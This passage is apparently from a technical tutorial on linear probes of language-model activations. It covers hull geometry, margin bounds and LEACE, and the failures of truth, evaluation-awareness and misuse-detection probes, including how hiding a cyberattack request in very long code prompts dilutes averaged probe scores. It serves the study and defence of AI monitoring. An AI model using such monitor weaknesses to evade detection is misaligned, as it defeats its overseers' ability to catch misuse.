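Balestriero and colleagues quote the theorem as a result about a single new point, but it concerns the whole sample. Any of the n points could fall inside the hull of the others, so it can become likely that at least one does while the chance for any particular point is still tiny. The chance for one new point equals the share of the ball's volume that the hull fills. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020), in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*, cite a proof by Peter Pivovarov that this share stays near zero until the sample has roughly d^(d/2) points,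 which is 10^100 for d = 100. The correct threshold therefore supports the claim about new points more strongly than the quoted one does.

The threshold depends on the shape of the distribution. In a cube, about 2.14^d points are enough, or about 10^33 for d = 100. *On the Expected Number of Facets for the Convex Hull of Samples* (Zhao, Tong and Huang, 2024) proves that a certain sample size is enough for a Gaussian cloud, but that size grows faster than c^d for any constant c.

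The number of points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through d dimensions, and the number needed still grew exponentially with d. When they confined a Gaussian cloud to a four-dimensional flat space, adding dimensions to the surrounding space did not change the number.

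They also tested activations from ResNet-18, an image network, trained on ImageNet. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 coordinates at random and counted the test images whose activations fell inside the hull of the training images' activations:

| Images | Training images | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR photographs | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
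| ImageNet photographs | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A point inside a hull stays inside when we drop coordinates, so the shares for all 512 coordinates can only be lower.

### Why being outside the hull does not predict errors

The same networks classify most test images correctly, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, agrees that it is a poor indicator but disputes that networks extrapolate. He compressed the 128 activations in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers with an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input as a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images lay inside the training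 hull. Accuracy depended more on how close a test image was to the training images than on whether it was inside the hull.

The compression is nonlinear, so a point inside the hull of the compressed data can be outside the hull of the activations. All perfect probes are guaranteed to agree only inside the hull of the activations. Bonnasse-Gahot's result helps explain why networks generalise, but it does not guarantee that perfect linear probes agree on points outside that hull.

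A probe can nevertheless be reliable far outside the hull, because it uses only one number, w·x. Suppose w is already fixed, and a researcher computes this score for n concept activations held out from fitting. If a new concept activation comes from the same distribution, all n + 1 activations are equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one scores below all the others with probability at most 1/(n + 1), whatever the dimension. With n = 999, that is 0.1%. The new activation may lie outside the hull in thousands of directions, but this does not affect the probe if w·x stays in its usual range.

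### Choosing one hyperplane among many

A finite separable sample has infinitely many separating hyperplanes, because a small enough change to w or b leaves every activation on the correct side. These hyperplanes can classify new activations differently, so the method used to select one can affect the predictions.

When a hyperplane separates the training activations, the loss for logistic regression without a penalty has no minimum. As in the six-point example, scaling up a separating w and b brings the loss ever closer to zero, but no finite w and b make it zero. In practice, the hyperplane you get depends on when the fitting routine stops.

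A ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² increases the loss for long weight vectors. Gao and colleagues note that this restores a finite solution if the sample contains both classes. The solution is also unique, because the penalised loss is strictly convex. For one concept activation at 1 and one rest activation at −1, symmetry gives b = 0, and w satisfies w(1 + e^w) = 1/λ. This gives w = 1.63 for λ = 0.1, 3.36 for λ = 0.01 and 5.25 for λ = 0.001, and w grows without limit as λ approaches zero. In a general separable sample, the direction of w approaches that of the largest-margin hyperplane as λ approaches zero. A hard-margin support vector machine finds this hyperplane directly.

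A stronger penalty also makes w less sensitive to the particular sample. For each of 18 combinations of model and dataset, Gao and colleagues refitted the probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data, and compared the resulting directions. The typical absolute cosine between two directions was 0.90 (about 26 degrees) with a penalty tuned on separate data and 0.81 (about 36 degrees) with a fixed weak penalty. The difference of means was more stable on average than either probe's direction, but it scored 7 percentage points below the tuned probe in the accuracy tests.

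### A bound based on the margin

A large margin allows a guarantee about new activations that does not explicitly depend on the dimension. The perceptron provides a simple example. As before, we append a 1 to each activation so that every hyperplane passes through the origin. Let M be the greatest length among the extended vectors and γ the largest margin. By Novikoff's theorem, the perceptron makes at most (M/γ)² mistakes.

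Take N + 1 labelled activations and set one of them aside. If the perceptron never made a mistake on that activation when it ran on all N + 1, then leaving it out changes none of the updates. The final probe is the same and classifies it correctly. The perceptron can therefore fail on at most (M/γ)² of the N + 1 activations that we could have set aside. If all of them come independently from one distribution, the activation set aside is as good as a new one, so

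expected error rate on a new activation ≤ the average of (M/γ)² / (N + 1).

With M/γ = 10 and N = 9,999, the bound is 1%.

This result averages over possible samples. A standard bound from learning theory covers the particular probe that a researcher has fitted. Fix γ in advance, let w̃ = (w, b) have length 1, and write x̃ᵢ for the extended activations and yᵢ for their labels, 1 or −1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, every such probe satisfies

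error rate ≤ (share of the sample with yᵢ w̃·x̃ᵢ < γ) + 2M/(γ√N) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

The first term allows for activations inside the margin or on the wrong side, so the sample need not be separable, but the guarantee is weaker as a result. With no such activations, M/γ = 10 and δ = 5%, the bound is 21% at N = 10,000 and 2.1% at N = 1,000,000.

The margin also shows when a sample is separable only because the activations have so many dimensions. Suppose N + 1 extended activations are mutually orthogonal and all have length M. Some hyperplane separates them however they are labeled, but the largest possible margin is M/√(N + 1). The perceptron bound is then 100%, so it gives no guarantee for new activations.

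Both bounds assume that activations are independent and correctly labeled, and that new activations come from the same distribution as the sample. The bounds are not guaranteed to hold when a monitor is used on longer prompts or a different style of writing, however large its margin was on the sample.

### The best probe for overlapping classes

Two Gaussian clouds that each cover the whole space have no separating hyperplane, but one hyperplane still makes the fewest errors. Suppose that the clouds are equally common, have the same covariance matrix Σ and have means that differ by Δμ. The scores w·x then form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is

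w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw),

and w = Σ⁻¹Δμ makes it as large as possible.

For example, let Δμ = (2, 0), and let both coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0.6. Along the difference of means, w = (2, 0), the centres are 2 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them misclassifies the 15.9% of activations that lie more than 1 standard deviation from their own centre towards the other. The best direction, which is proportional to (1, −0.6), increases the distance to 2.5 standard deviations and lowers the error rate to 10.6%. The AUROCs are 0.92 and 0.96, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 can still misclassify about one activation in ten.

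The best threshold depends on how common the concept is. If only 1% of activations have it, the threshold that minimises total errors misses 72% of those activations and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. Its error rate is 0.8%, barely better than the 1% from never detecting the concept. A monitor that must catch most cases needs a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms.

### Equal means and LEACE

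The concept set and the rest set can overlap so much that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) show in *LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form* that, for the usual convex losses, such as logistic loss, this happens exactly when the two sets have the same mean.

Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each class is at least the loss at that class's average score. If both classes have mean μ, both average scores are w·μ + b, so predicting that score for every activation does at least as well as the probe. The other half of the proof begins at the best constant guess under logistic loss, with w = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is then −π(1 − π)Δμ, where π is the share of activations that have the concept. If the means differ, a small step in w along Δμ therefore lowers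 the loss.

The result holds for loss but not always for accuracy. In the exclusive-or example, both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so no linear predictor has lower logistic loss than a constant guess. A line can still classify three of the four points correctly.

If the two classes in a finite sample have the same mean activation, no linear probe can separate them perfectly. Weighting the activations in each class equally gives this shared mean, so it lies in both convex hulls. The hulls can also overlap when the means differ, so different means don't guarantee that a perfect probe exists.

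LEACE uses the condition to remove a concept. For a yes-or-no concept it replaces each activation x with

x − [w·(x − μ)/(w·Δμ)] Δμ, where w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

and μ and Σ are now the mean and covariance of all activations together. This makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. A nonlinear probe may still detect the concept. A linear probe may also fit a small new sample perfectly, simply because the activations have many dimensions.

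### Truth probes on other kinds of statement

A fitted hyperplane can fail on data outside its training distribution. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning that the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data handled negation well.

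A probe on an early layer seems to detect something like whether the city and the country belong together, which is the opposite of truth when the sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues measured the share of truth-related variation along two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that does not. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 for the reversing direction and 0.1 for the other. Both were about 0.33 at layer 12, and the direction that does not reverse dominated in later layers.

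Probes also generalise better in larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes transfer to negated statements on six topics. Probes on Llama-2-7B transferred on none, those on Llama-3.1-8B on four, and those on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on all six.

A change of task is harder to handle. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to tell whether a model's answer was correct, and found that they did not transfer reliably between tasks. Sparse probes, which use only a few coordinates, had almost no coordinates in common across tasks.

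One hyperplane can separate true from false answers on two tasks even when probes fitted to each task have orthogonal directions. Suppose that true and false answers have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on one task, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) on the other. Probes fitted separately have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neither can distinguish true from false answers on the other task. But a probe with direction w = (1, 1) separates them on both tasks.

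*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found this pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for each kind of truthfulness had an AUROC above 0.95 on their own data. Probes for sycophantic lying, and for a kind of lying the paper calls expectation-inverted, failed on five other types of truth. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds performed well on every dataset, so there was a good common direction that the narrower samples were not enough to determine.

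*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar failure. If a model gives the prescribed answer in every training example, a probe cannot distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer. More test data of the same kind cannot expose the error, so the paper recommends test cases in which the two differ.

According to Leask and Al Moubayed, probes fitted to a base model sometimes transfer poorly to its fine-tuned version, partly because fine-tuning applies a simple transformation to the activation space. If that transformation is linear and invertible, a separating hyperplane still exists, but its w is different.

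### Evaluation probes and the format of a prompt

Probes for whether a model is being tested face the same ambiguity, because test prompts usually look different from users' messages. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the source of a prompt from its format by using four sets of prompts. Two sets came from tests, one in the usual rigid format and one made of casual lines from a dialogue test. The other two came from real users' conversations, one unchanged and one that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice or structured word problems.

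The standard probe learned from formatted test prompts and casual user messages, with 1,076 of each. The paired probe learned from all four sets. The table gives the share of prompts that each classified as tests, from activations at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| formatted tests | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| casual tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| casual user messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
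| reformatted user messages | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the format. Rewriting user messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so formal language was not the cause.

The paired probe shows that one hyperplane can separate nearly all the prompts by origin, but it is less certain that this hyperplane detects testing. Devbunova evaluated the probe on a held-out fifth of the same four sets, and both sets of user messages came from the same collection, so the probe could have learned to recognise that collection instead. Evaluating it on test prompts and user messages from new sources would resolve this.

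### Misuse probes and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect cyberattack requests under changes that occur in deployment. They chose thresholds using short prompts, then tested the probes on other data that included attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code. The table compares averaging a linear probe's scores over all tokens with taking the highest value of a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight.

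| Test data | Average score | Highest moving average |
|---|---|---|
| short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 5.4% |
| known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% |
| false alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| false alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| false alarms on harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% |

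Averaging explains the failure on long prompts. If a request of 1,000 tokens sits among 900,000 tokens of code, its activations get only about 0.1% of the weight in the average. The averaged activation is therefore nearly equal to the average for the code alone, and any gap along w shrinks in proportion.

Taking the highest moving average avoids this dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many chances to exceed the threshold. The rule also no longer corresponds to one hyperplane, because it labels the concept "absent" only if every moving average stays below the threshold. The "absent" region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces in the space of all the tokens' activations, which makes it convex, though the "present" region usually is not.

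Training on long prompts also helped. A nonlinear probe that weights tokens by learned attention missed 87.9% of long attacks after training on short prompts, and 1.3% after training that included long ones. Including long prompts increased the training cost 22-fold.

### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe that works on new data shows that the activations contain a readable difference, but the model may not use that difference. Heidari and colleagues compared their evaluation probe's scores with a judge model's ratings of how openly each model mentioned being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value for all six models, and was generally no higher than for random directions. A correlation can't establish whether the direction influences what the model writes. Testing that requires changing the activations.

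Marks and Tegmark ran such a test for truth. They gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about the meanings of Spanish words and asked whether each was true. They added a probe direction θ to the model's activations while it processed false statements, and subtracted θ for true ones. They scaled θ so that adding it moved the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one.

The outcome was the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means that the intervention changed nothing, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. With directions fitted to statements about cities, the effects were:

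| Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements with similar accuracy, and each shift moved the score by the full distance between the class means. Crossing a hyperplane that separates true from false was therefore not enough to change the model's answer. The logistic probe detects the concept partly by cancelling other features, so adding its direction to the activations can barely affect whether the model labels a statement true. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two probes' false-to-true effects were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.58.

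A strong effect from adding a direction does not show which concept the direction represents either. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction as the difference between mean activations on texts with likely and unlikely endings, none of which were factual statements. A probe using this direction performed worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, yet adding the direction to activations in LLaMA-2-13B had an effect of 0.70. Truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements used for this test, so the result does not show which of the two the model was using.
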